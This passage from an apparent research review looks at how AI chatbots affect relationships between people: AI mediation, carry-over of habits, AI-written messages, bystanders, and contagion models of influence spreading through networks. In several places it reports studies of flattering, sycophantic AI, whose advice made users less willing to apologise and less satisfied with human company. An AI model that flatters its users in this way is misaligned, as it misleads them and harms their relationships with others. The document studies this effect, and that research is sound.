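After the AI mediator spoke, the negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators produced no significant change. The AI also suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in return for removing a review, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

It is less clear that the AI helped people reach agreement. Someone walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but these differences weren't statistically significant. With groups this small, the AI mediator could have cut walkaways by about 25 percentage points compared with no mediator, or increased them by about 11. The emotion scores are also uncertain, because another AI model produced them and its anger scores only moderately matched those of human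 raters.

The dispute was invented, the buyer wasn't human and the human mediators had no training. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI would help people who have known each other for decades, or do better than a professional mediator.

Two smaller projects involved more personal relationships. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples who used a chatbot together described it as a neutral third party that could help them step back from a tense moment. These are users' impressions rather than measured changes in how couples argue. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI that prepares people for mediation over a conflict between roommates. Its two studies, with 38 and 22 participants, measured attitudes right after the preparation and did not cover the mediation itself.

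AI may also help people get on with political opponents. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment with chatbots that supported either the participant's party or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. Conversations that defied people's expectations about the parties reduced polarization. But some participants didn't notice when a chatbot from their own side disagreed with them, possibly because it was so respectful. Users may likewise miss the criticism in tactful advice about a quarrel, and so see no reason to apologise.

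## Do habits formed with AI carry over into dealings with people?

When a man asks an AI about a quarrel with his sister, using it can affect how he then talks to her, apart from any advice it gives. He might speak to her as curtly as he types to a chatbot, or expect her to understand him as readily as it seems to. He might also send her an apology the AI wrote, so she would be reading the AI's words even if his own habits hadn't changed.

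Habits formed with AI could make people treat each other better or worse. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* calls these possibilities "relief" and "practice". Suppose someone who is angry with his boss insults a chatbot. Relief would mean that he has vented his anger and is gentler with his family that evening, while practice would mean that he has got used to insulting whoever annoys him. The paper considers practice more likely, but its examples of angry users are hypothetical.

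### How people talk to AI

Open rudeness to AI is rare. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations and rated 0.9% as rude, 5.6% as polite and 81.5% as blunt, meaning the user gave short commands without a "please" or any response to what the AI had written. If everyday use teaches people a bad habit, it is more likely to be curtness than abuse.

People have typed two-word commands into search engines for decades without talking that way to each other. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which politeness faded faster in conversations with AI than with people, and users kept their softer phrasing for humans. That suggests people have separate manners for machines. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* calls the effect on real life unclear, and points out that an insult to an assistant doesn't hurt the assistant.

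Some parents worry that a child who orders a voice assistant around will do the same to a grandparent. The experiments described here don't test this, because they followed adults, mostly for less than an hour, while the worry is about habits built over years by children who are still learning manners.

### What people do minutes later

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* reports two experiments from 2024 in which participants worked with the same AI model for under three minutes. Some believed it was an AI and others believed it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI were more demanding, and then judged another supposed participant more harshly in an unrelated task. Because everyone worked with the same model, their beliefs about it must have caused the difference.

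The tone people take with an AI may also affect how they treat other people. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), people who had just used ChatGPT wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had skipped a required product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work expressed more negative emotion in the email than those who had praised it (2.21 compared with 1.38). This fits better with the idea that harshness toward an AI is practice for harshness toward people than with the idea that it relieves anger. But the difference could also come from praise making people kinder rather than blame making them harsher, or from a passing mood.

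The largest experiments used a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by not cooperating. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds with a simple program presented as either a bot or a person. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person they hadn't met before.

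People who had played with a "bot" cooperated less with the new person. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were 26% lower, so someone who would otherwise have cooperated in 60% of rounds would do so in about 53%. The first experiment found a larger drop, but people in its bot group were more likely to doubt that their new partner was real. Lower empathy towards the bot seemed to explain part of the effect.

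The first partner's behaviour also affected how participants treated the new person. Participants cooperated more if their first partner had always cooperated, or had copied the participant's last move, than if it had chosen at random. In the second experiment, this benefit disappeared within about five rounds. A first partner that never cooperated made participants less cooperative, an effect that took a few rounds to appear and then lasted. These effects were about as large for supposed bots as for supposed people.

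The programs couldn't talk, so they had little in common with a chatbot. Also, no participants skipped the first game, so it is unclear whether playing with a "bot" lowered later cooperation or playing with a "person" raised it.

### After a chatbot that always agrees

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps protect the environment, and then discuss it by text with a person. The chatbot always agreed with some participants, always disagreed with others, and gave both sides to the rest.

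| Chatbot | Changed position after the chatbot | Exchanges with the person that expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% |

The chatbot that opposed people changed more minds, but the one that reinforced their views made them more willing to say "good point" to a human who disagreed. The researchers suggest that people imitated the chatbot's agreeable style. If they are right, flattery could make people more pleasant to others for a while, even though flattering advice can make them less willing to apologise.

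This evidence is weak. Agreement differed significantly only between the people who had used the agreeing chatbot and those who had used the opposing one, so the first may have made people more agreeable or the second may have made them less so. The researchers also analysed 502 exchanges as if they were independent, although each participant contributed about six, so a few unusually agreeable people could have strongly influenced the result. The human partner was a research assistant who followed a script, disagreeing at first and then moving towards consensus.

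### A robot on the team

A machine can also change how people treat each other while it is present. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) had 153 people play 30 rounds of a railway-building game in groups of three, with one small humanoid robot in each group. After each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark (self-disclosure, a personal story or humour), made a neutral remark about the game, or stayed silent.

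Participants whose robot made vulnerable remarks talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, about twice as long as those with a neutral or silent robot. Most of the extra talk was between the humans, who also described their groups as more fun. The robot's remarks may have made it easier for others to speak up.

Kindness from a robot can have a downside, though. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, a robot gave verbal support to the one outsider in a group. The outsider contributed more, but the other people gave them fewer small signs of listening, such as "mm-hm". They may have felt that the robot was already doing this. Neither experiment shows whether people behaved differently once the robot had gone.

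### Do people become less patient with each other?

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested whether flattering AI makes human company seem like harder work. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or neutral AI, then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD) than those who had talked to the neutral one.

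The same researchers ran a three-week trial to look for changes in people's social lives. Participants with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They spent no less time with other people and didn't feel significantly less understood by them. But while participants with the neutral AI felt better understood by humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, the difference was only 0.13 points for those with the flattering AI.

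Ibrahim and her co-authors think the narrower lead made human company less satisfying. That is plausible, but the trial provides stronger evidence that satisfaction fell than that the narrower lead caused the fall, because the flattering AI differed in other ways. For example, its advice was more self-centred, and people were more inclined to follow it. Someone who tells a friend "I need to put myself first" on an AI's advice may have a less satisfying evening as a result.

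This is the most direct evidence here that AI can reduce people's tolerance for the effort human relationships take. The effect was a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the study compared the AI with another AI rather than with no AI. Any claim that the effect grows over years or eventually leads people to withdraw from their friends is conjecture.

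### Practising difficult conversations

If habits carry over, good ones might too. A woman who dreads asking her landlord for repairs could rehearse with an AI that plays him, hear his likely excuses and prepare her answers.

The experiment with opinionated chatbots gives this idea some support. About 60% of participants recognised that the chatbot had helped with the later discussion, and those who faced the opposing chatbot often praised its reasoning. But they trusted it less than other participants trusted the other two versions, so people may not choose the chatbot that would challenge them most. The experiment also used economic growth as its topic, which is much easier to discuss than a landlord's broken promises.

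Rehearsing a hard conversation with an AI could also replace the conversation itself. People who feel they have talked enough after a flattering chat might never call the friend they meant to talk to. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who have a hard conversation coming up and randomly assigning half to rehearse with an AI and half to make notes. They would then check whether the conversation took place and ask the other person how it went.

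### When AI writes the message

AI can also help write the messages people send each other. An early example was the "smart reply", a short suggested answer that someone can send with a tap. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text, and randomly offered smart replies to both, one or neither of the members of each pair.

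Smart replies made up about 14% of the messages. When one person used more of them, the other wrote more positive messages, felt closer to that person and rated them as more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using smart replies rated that partner as colder and less cooperative. Suspicion correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some people were blamed for suggestions they hadn't used. The suspicion may not have caused the harsh ratings, though, because people may have become suspicious of partners who already seemed cold.

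The warmth depended on which replies the software suggested. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's standard suggestions did. But conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than conversations without suggestions.

Chatbots can now write whole messages. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", such as a thank-you letter to a close friend or an application for a job as a nanny. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but participants received different information about them before rating Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. A score of 0 is the average.

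| What participants learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it all and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People judged Alex very harshly if they knew that AI had written the email, but if nobody mentioned AI, they seemed not to consider the possibility. Zhu and Molnar used a simple formula to work out how suspicious people were when they did consider it. If p is the chance they give to AI having written the email, their impression should be a weighted average of the two certain cases:

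0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

This gives a p of about 0.19, or roughly one in five, while 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. The researchers conclude that people are too trusting. But the two figures measure different things, because someone who used AI for one message in those two weeks probably wrote most of the others alone.

AI use could also harm people who write their own messages. If readers came to assume a 50% chance that AI wrote a message, the average impression would fall to about −0.28 under the formula, even for a sender who wrote every word. This assumes that the penalty for using AI stays the same, but it might shrink as using AI becomes normal. Zhu and Molnar collected their data in November 2024, so readers may already be more suspicious, more forgiving or both.

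### Why people mind

A thank-you letter normally shows that the sender took some trouble. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the idea that the sender has outsourced the effort. This fits an experiment that Zhu and Molnar cite, in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology, but minded less if the AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar.

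*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a related explanation, that an AI label makes a message a weaker clue to the sender's character. Readers took labelled apologies as weaker evidence of warmth and labelled messages of blame as weaker evidence of coldness. An apology labelled as AI-written may therefore do the sender little good, but a labelled accusation might also do the sender less harm.

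The penalty for AI-labelled writing depends on what the reader is judging. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites one experiment in which an AI label lowered trust in Airbnb hosts, and a larger one in which it had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found a text. Readers may not care who wrote a factual text, but they do care whether a friend's thanks are sincere. Users of AI writing tools seem to agree. According to research summarised in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), they find the tools acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships.

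### People who never chose to use the assistant

AI assistants can affect people who neither use them nor receive messages from them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how assistants built for one user come to involve others. Family members may share an account, or an assistant may negotiate with someone on its user's behalf. An assistant that can read its user's email can piece together sensitive facts about the user's friends, and one that listens through a microphone may record whoever is in the room.

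Private prompts can also come up in a quarrel. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 people in South Korea who shared AI accounts. One of them had fought with a girlfriend and asked the AI, "isn't she the one at fault?" The girlfriend confronted the interviewee about the wording and said she saw things differently. Reading the prompt gave her a new grievance, but also let her answer a one-sided account she would normally never have seen.

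Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted to reading other people's chats. One mother read what her son had written after a scolding and felt it might have been better not to know. Another interviewee learned that her brother had gastroenteritis and was glad she had looked. Because their chats weren't private, some people deleted them or opened separate accounts, and one began writing to the AI more politely because others might read the messages.

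These interviews show what can happen but not how often, and they cover only people who share accounts. The review by Chen, Lu and colleagues lists 118 examples of risk, 94 of them backed by evidence from the study concerned, but the number of examples in research papers doesn't show how common a problem is in real life. They also left out studies that didn't identify a risk, so their review doesn't show how the harms compare with benefits such as shared planning.

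Researchers had built or tested a remedy for only 32 of the 118. Some remedies filter out bystanders' voices before the assistant processes a recording. Such a filter can't protect the sister when her brother types his complaint about her, because she is the subject he wants help with.

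## How do models describe influence passing from person to person?

The experiments on advice and habits measured how AI affects its users and, at most, the next person they deal with, but the influence could travel further. If a man takes a chatbot's advice to stop apologising to his sister, she may become slower to apologise to her husband, who may then be less patient with his colleagues. This would be social contagion, the spread of a belief, feeling or behaviour through exposure to people who already have it.

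Long chains of influence are hard to follow in an experiment, so researchers also use mathematical models. They start with a rule for how one person affects another and work out what would happen to a whole population if everyone followed it. The best-known models are decades older than chatbots. The simplest way to include an AI in them is as an outside influence that reaches many people directly, although some newer models treat AIs as participants.

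### Adoption thresholds

An adoption threshold is the share or number of people who must have adopted something before a given person does. One employee might send AI-written birthday messages as soon as the tool exists, while another might wait until half the office sends them.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained the idea with a crowd that might riot. Each person joins when the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, and the risk of arrest falls as more people join. The riot then grows by this rule:

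r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or lower will have joined by the next step. The riot stops growing when a step adds nobody new.

Suppose that in a crowd of 100, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. As Granovetter points out, newspapers would describe the two crowds very differently, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

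Such jumps also happen when thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter worked out a case where thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is just above.

If the use of AI companions spreads in this way, two schools with almost identical pupils could end up with very different levels of use. The difference alone wouldn't show that the pupils in one school were lonelier. An accurate forecast would also need to account for how thresholds are distributed among pupils, not just the average.

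Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Researchers can infer them afterwards from the order in which people adopted something, but that only redescribes what happened. Granovetter reports a better test by David Dozier, who studied family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used data from 18 villages to link women's characteristics to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted adoption better than standard methods only when those characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, and some of the characteristics couldn't have been measured in advance.

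### One source or several

People also differ in whose behaviour they notice. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people rioting. Fifteen of the rioters are among his 20 friends, and if each friend counts as two strangers, the share he perceives is 63/120, or 52.5%, so he joins.

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes two ways in which things spread from person to person. In a simple contagion, one source is enough, as with a cold or a football score. In a complex contagion, a person does something only after seeing at least two different people do it.

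Needing several sources is different from needing several exposures. If a single exposure has a probability P of passing something on, the chance that E exposures will do so is 1 − (1 − P)ᴱ. With P = 0.1, ten exposures give a 65% chance, even if they all come from the same colleague. In a complex contagion, even a hundred exposures from that colleague would have no effect, because people need to be exposed by several sources.

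Centola and Macy give four reasons why people may need several sources:

- Some behaviour is more worthwhile, or less costly, when others join in.
- A surprising story is more credible when different people tell it.
- Several adopters can make unusual behaviour seem acceptable.
- People can amplify each other's emotions when they gather.

A false fact from a chatbot might therefore spread after one telling, while the habit of confiding in a chatbot might spread only to people who have several friends who already do it.

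The distinction affects which social ties help something spread. Suppose 100 people sit in a circle, and each knows the two nearest people on each side. Persons 1 and 2 take up a habit that others adopt only after two people they know have done so. Person 3 knows both of them, so person 3 adopts it. Person 4 knows persons 2 and 3 and adopts it next, and the habit spreads around the circle in this way.

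If a long tie between persons 1 and 50 replaced the tie between persons 1 and 3, a rumour that needs only one source would reach person 50 and start spreading there. The habit wouldn't, because person 50 would know only one adopter. Person 3 would also know only one, so the habit would stop on that side and could reach person 3 only from the other direction. Complex contagions therefore spread best across what Centola and Macy call wide bridges, where several people in one group know several people in another. *Complex contagions* (2022) adds that social media can create wide bridges between people who live far apart.

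This conclusion depends on people always following their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that long ties speed up the spread again if people sometimes adopt at random. In the circle, person 50 might occasionally take up the habit after seeing just one person do it. If a neighbour then did the same, the habit could spread from there too.

### Influence as an infection

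Epidemic models divide people into groups according to whether they have a disease. In the SIR model, they are susceptible, infected or recovered, and recovery makes them immune. For a belief, infected people are those who currently hold it:

dI/dt = bSI − gI

I is the share of people who hold the belief, S is the share who could still acquire it, and dI/dt is how fast I changes. The transmission rate b measures how quickly believers convince others, and the recovery rate g measures how quickly believers give up the belief.

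The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one believer convinces before giving up the belief, if nobody else holds it yet. In this model it equals b/g. Suppose g is 0.4 per week, so people believe a false rumour for 1/0.4 = 2.5 weeks on average. If b is 0.8 per week, each believer convinces two others at first, and the number of believers grows. It falls once so many people have stopped believing the rumour that each believer convinces fewer than one other person. If b is 0.3 per week, each believer convinces only 0.75 others even at the start, and the rumour dies out.

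In the related SIS model, people who recover become susceptible again. This suits moods and habits better, since someone who has stopped relying on a chatbot can start again after a bad week. With a reproduction number of 2, a rumour in the SIR model eventually disappears, while a habit in the SIS model settles at a level where half the population has it.

Researchers have applied such models to rumours for half a century, according to *Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, and now use extended versions for emotions. But people can also acquire a feeling or a habit without catching it from anyone. Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010) added this possibility to the SIS model in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*. They applied the extended model to obesity, using three decades of data on participants in the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts and their friends,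 relatives and colleagues.

People became obese at a rate of about 2% a year, plus half a percentage point for each obese contact. Each year, about 4% of obese people stopped being obese. The reproduction number was 0.35, so obesity could not have sustained itself through contact alone. In the model, contact still raised the long-run share of people who were obese from about 35% to 42%. Hill and colleagues put the range for the 42% figure at 25% to 54%.

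The size of the social effect is more doubtful than the logic of the model. Hill and colleagues looked at ties that already existed, so people weren't choosing new friends of a similar weight. But two friends who have long restaurant lunches together may both gain weight from the food, one a few years before the other, and the method would count the second friend's weight gain as caused by the first's.

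### An AI that keeps restarting the spread

The model of Hill and colleagues can also describe a view that people get from an AI and then pass on to each other:

dI/dt = (bI + e)(1 − I) − gI

I is now the share of people who are influenced, and 1 − I is the share who are not. Uninfluenced people adopt the view from influenced people at rate bI and directly from the AI at rate e. Influenced people drop the view at rate g and can later adopt it again.

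Take invented values of b = 0.3, g = 0.4 and e = 0.02 per week. The influenced share stops changing when as many people take up the view as drop it. Setting dI/dt to zero and rearranging gives:

0.3I² + 0.12I − 0.02 = 0

The positive solution is about 0.127, so about 12.7% of people are influenced at any time. If people never passed the view on, b would be 0 and the share would be e/(e + g) = 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%.

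Ignoring the AI, the reproduction number is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the view would die out if the AI stopped promoting it. While the AI continues, contact between people makes its effect about 2.7 times as large. To see why, suppose the AI directly convinces 100 people. They convince 75 others, who convince about 56 more, and so on, for a total of 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400. The actual multiplier is lower than 4 because some of the people that believers talk to already hold the view.

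A reproduction number below 1 is much less reassuring for an AI that talks to people every day than for a disease that arrives once, because each new conversation can start another short chain of influence.

The forecast depends heavily on what happens after someone is influenced. The table keeps b and e the same and changes only that assumption.

| After taking up the view, people | Long-run share influenced | Share if people never pass it on |
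|---|---|---|
| Keep it for 2.5 weeks on average, and can take it up again | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Keep it for 5 weeks on average, and can take it up again | 42% | 9% |
| Keep it for 2.5 weeks on average, then become immune | 0% | 0% |
| Keep it for good | 100% | 100% |

Doubling how long people hold the view more than triples the share of people influenced, because the reproduction number rises from 0.75 to 1.5. In the British persuasion experiments of 2025, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If this is because 60% of those persuaded had returned to their old opinion, g would be about 0.23 per week. With the same invented values for b and e, more than a third of people would stay influenced. But the average effect could also have fallen because everyone drifted partway back, which this model can't represent.

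### Adopters who never drop out

The last row of the table corresponds to a model that the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass wanted to forecast when people would buy a new product for the first time. At any moment, people who haven't yet bought it do so at this rate:

p + qF

F is the share of eventual buyers who already have the product. The number p stands for outside influence, such as advertising, which doesn't depend on how many others have bought. The number q stands for imitation, which grows as more people own the product. To get the speed at which F grows, multiply the rate by the share who have yet to buy:

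dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

This is the equation for the AI example without recovery, with p in place of e and q in place of b. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.3 per week, 97% of people have adopted after 20 weeks, compared with 33% without imitation. Sales start slowly, peak after eight or nine weeks and then fall because few people are left to buy, so a graph of total adopters is shaped like a stretched S.

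Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* gives video recorders and answering machines as other products whose sales the model fits well.

A model of first purchases can reasonably leave out recovery, because nobody can undo a first purchase. The same model could describe how many people have ever tried an AI companion. It would work poorly for how many are emotionally dependent on one, or hold an opinion that a chatbot gave them, because people can stop being dependent or change their minds. Hill and colleagues make a similar point about happiness and obesity, which people can gain and lose repeatedly.

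### Opinions as averages

People often change their opinions by degrees, which models of adoption and infection leave out. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's:

yᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁y₁(t) + wᵢ₂y₂(t) + … + wᵢₙyₙ(t)

Here yᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢ₁ is the weight that person i gives to person 1. Each person's weights add up to 1. If a woman rates a policy at 40 out of 100, her friend rates it at 80, and she gives the friend a weight of 25%, her new rating is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50. If everyone in a group is connected, directly or through others, the group normally reaches complete agreement.

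Real groups often don't. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, treat DeGroot's model as a limiting case of a more general one, in which the circumstances that shaped a person's first opinion continue to affect it. In a simple version, each new opinion is:

α × (the weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − α) × (the person's first opinion)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how open a person is to influence, and DeGroot's model is the case where α approaches 1. A mother who opposes phones in schools because her son was bullied online still has that reason after every conversation, so her α is lower. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) explains that people who hold on to their original views in this way can prevent a group from ever reaching consensus.

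### A small, constant pull from an AI

The model can also include an AI whose view never changes. If everyone gives that view a weight of 5% in each round and spreads the other 95% evenly across the group, the gap between the group's average view and the AI's shrinks by 5% per round. After 20 rounds, about 36% of the original gap (0.95²⁰) remains. Given enough rounds, everyone ends up agreeing with the AI, and a smaller weight would only delay this.

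Suppose instead that people also keep a weight of 20% on their first opinion, which leaves 75% for the group. Put the average first opinion at 0 and the AI's view at 100. The average stops moving at the value m for which another round changes nothing:

m = 0.05 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.75m

This gives 0.25m = 5, so m is 20. The average settles only 20% of the way to the AI's view, however many rounds follow. Friedkin and Johnsen's formula for one person facing another whose opinion never changes gives the same answer, 0.05/(1 − 0.75) = 0.20.

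| Rounds | Distance covered without anchoring | Distance covered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

The two forecasts are almost the same at first, so a short experiment would struggle to tell them apart. In the long run, one predicts total agreement with the AI, and the other predicts that people's views will stay four fifths as far from the AI's as they were at the start. The effect showed no sign of building up in the eight-week stealth experiment, which is weak evidence for anchoring.

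Conversation between people made the AI's effect 2.7 times as large in the infection example, but in the averaging example it only brings people's opinions closer together, without adding to the average shift. If people gave the 75% weight to their own latest opinion instead of the group's, the average would still settle at 20. So whether conversation multiplies an AI's influence depends on whether people pass on a view whole, as they do a rumour, or move partway towards each other's views.

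### The same curve from a common source

People can change their behaviour at the same time without influencing each other. Granovetter quotes the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. The rain is a common source, one influence that reaches many people directly. An AI assistant with hundreds of millions of users could be another common source. If teenagers at a school all start apologising in the same phrases, they may be copying each other, or they may be using the same chatbot.

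A graph of how many people have changed can't show how the influence reached them. In the Bass example, the rate at which the remaining people adopt rises from 2% to nearly 32% a week because they imitate a growing number of adopters. If nobody imitated anyone, but people spent more and more time with an AI so that its direct influence rose along the same path, the curve would be identical. Centola and Macy note that simple and complex contagions also often produce similar S-shaped curves.

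A study of doctors shows how easily researchers can confuse the two explanations. In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel tracked how doctors in four Illinois cities began to prescribe a new antibiotic, tetracycline. Their study became a standard example of social contagion. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalysed data on 121 of the doctors and added the amount of advertising in three medical magazines, which the original study had left out.

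When the analysis left out advertising data, doctors with the most exposure to colleagues who had adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of adopting it as doctors with no such exposure. The effect of colleagues was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included advertising. Lederle, the drug's first manufacturer, had budgeted for about two mailings a week to every doctor in the United States during the first year, so doctors had little need to hear about the drug from colleagues.

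The doctors may still have influenced each other. Advertising increased during the same months that colleagues were adopting the drug, so the data can't cleanly separate the two influences. In one of the four versions of the analysis, the most exposed doctors still had about 1.7 times the odds of adopting the drug, though chance could explain that. The safer conclusion is that the original evidence for contagion was much weaker than it had seemed.

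*The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found that marketing and contagion both affected whether doctors in Manhattan adopted a product. Contagion increased the effect of the marketing by about 11%, far less than in the invented AI example.

If the AI were the only source of a harmful influence, a company or regulator could stop new cases by correcting the assistant, and existing cases would fade at their own pace. If people also passed the influence on, with a reproduction number above 1, it would keep spreading after the correction.

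To tell the two apart, researchers need a cause that reaches one person but not that person's friends. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain, with data from millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also that of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The change most likely reached those friends through other people. A similar test for AI would need an update that changed one person's assistant but not their friends' assistants.

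## What changes in these models when some participants are AI?

AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on their own) now post on social media, and some people talk to AI companions much as they talk to friends. Some newer network models therefore include AIs as members of the network instead of treating them as a constant outside influence. In these models, AIs can copy a behaviour they see in others, pass it on and learn from what people say.

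### AI agents with lower thresholds

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, measured the adoption thresholds of AI agents by repeating two experiments that some of the researchers had already run with Americans. Participants chose 15 times among three policies for capturing and storing carbon in one experiment, and 14 times among three new messaging apps in the other. They could also choose none. The options differed in features such as cost or video calls, and in the share of the participant's friends who supposedly backed the policy or used the app, which ranged from 1% to 98%.

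For the AI version, the researchers gave a language model each participant's age, gender, education and income and had it choose as that person would. They did this with both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The choices reveal a threshold if we assume that friends add to an option's appeal in proportion to their number. Let V be the option's appeal when no friends have adopted it, U the appeal of choosing nothing, and β the extra appeal if all friends have adopted it. Someone adopts once V + βs exceeds U, where s is the share of friends who have adopted, so the threshold is:

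s = (U − V) / β

If an app falls short by 2 points and β is 5, the person switches when 40% of friends have done so. If β is 10, 20% is enough.

The AI agents tended to have lower thresholds than people in both experiments, though the paper plots the average thresholds without listing them. In the policy experiment, friends' support accounted for 13% of the weight in people's choices, 32% in Gemini's and 51% in GPT-3.5's. In the app experiment, friends were the most important factor for both people and AI agents.

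### How one low threshold starts a cascade

Suppose ten people sit in a circle and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Each person switches to a new app once two of their four contacts have switched. If only person 1 switches, the others each have at most one contact who uses the app, so no one else switches.

Now replace person 2 with an AI agent that needs only one contact:

1. The agent sees person 1 and switches.
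2. Persons 3 and 10 each know both person 1 and the agent, so they switch.
3. Persons 4 and 9 now have two contacts who use the app, and they switch.
4. Persons 5 and 8 follow, and then persons 6 and 7.

All ten have switched, although the eight people who followed the agent are as cautious as before. The agent's position matters. It would have had no effect if it had replaced person 6, who doesn't know person 1. One agent placed at random has a 44% chance of making the whole circle switch. Two agents have a 72% chance and three have an 88% chance, so adding agents makes the change more likely to spread widely.

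Hitz and colleagues ran more than 31,000 simulations of this kind on 18 real social networks, using the thresholds they had measured. They replaced varying shares of the people with AI agents and had a few members start out supporting the policy or using the app. On average, the policy or app always spread further when the share of agents was larger. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of a network and the starting members were a random 1%, policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in a human-only network, and apps gained 2.22 times as many users.

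The effect was smaller for policies, even though that was where AI agents and people differed most in how much they followed their friends. This is probably because people who pay little attention to their friends are hard to tip. If β is only 0.5 in the example above, the threshold is 400%, so no number of friends would be enough.

Both headline figures count AI agents as adopters. Suppose 10% of people switch apps in a human-only network. If AI agents replace a fifth of the people and every agent switches, the total becomes 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%. That is 2.8 times as many users, even though the remaining people behave as they did before. To measure how much AI agents influence people, we need the increase in the share of humans who switch.

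The weakest step is treating the answers of a language model playing a 40-year-old graduate as the behaviour of a real AI agent. The model won't pay more if the policy raises energy bills, and it has nobody to message on the new app. Outside the experiment, whoever runs an AI agent can instruct it to promote an app from the start or to ignore it. The simulations also assume that people respond to an AI agent's choice as they would to a friend's, an assumption that Hitz and colleagues say needs testing.

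### When an AI learns from the errors it spread

The AI agents in those simulations keep the same thresholds throughout. But developers retrain real models on text that people publish, and some of that text repeats an earlier model's output. Suppose a chatbot overstates the risk of a medicine. Users repeat the claim online, the developer trains the next version on their posts, and the new version makes the same claim.

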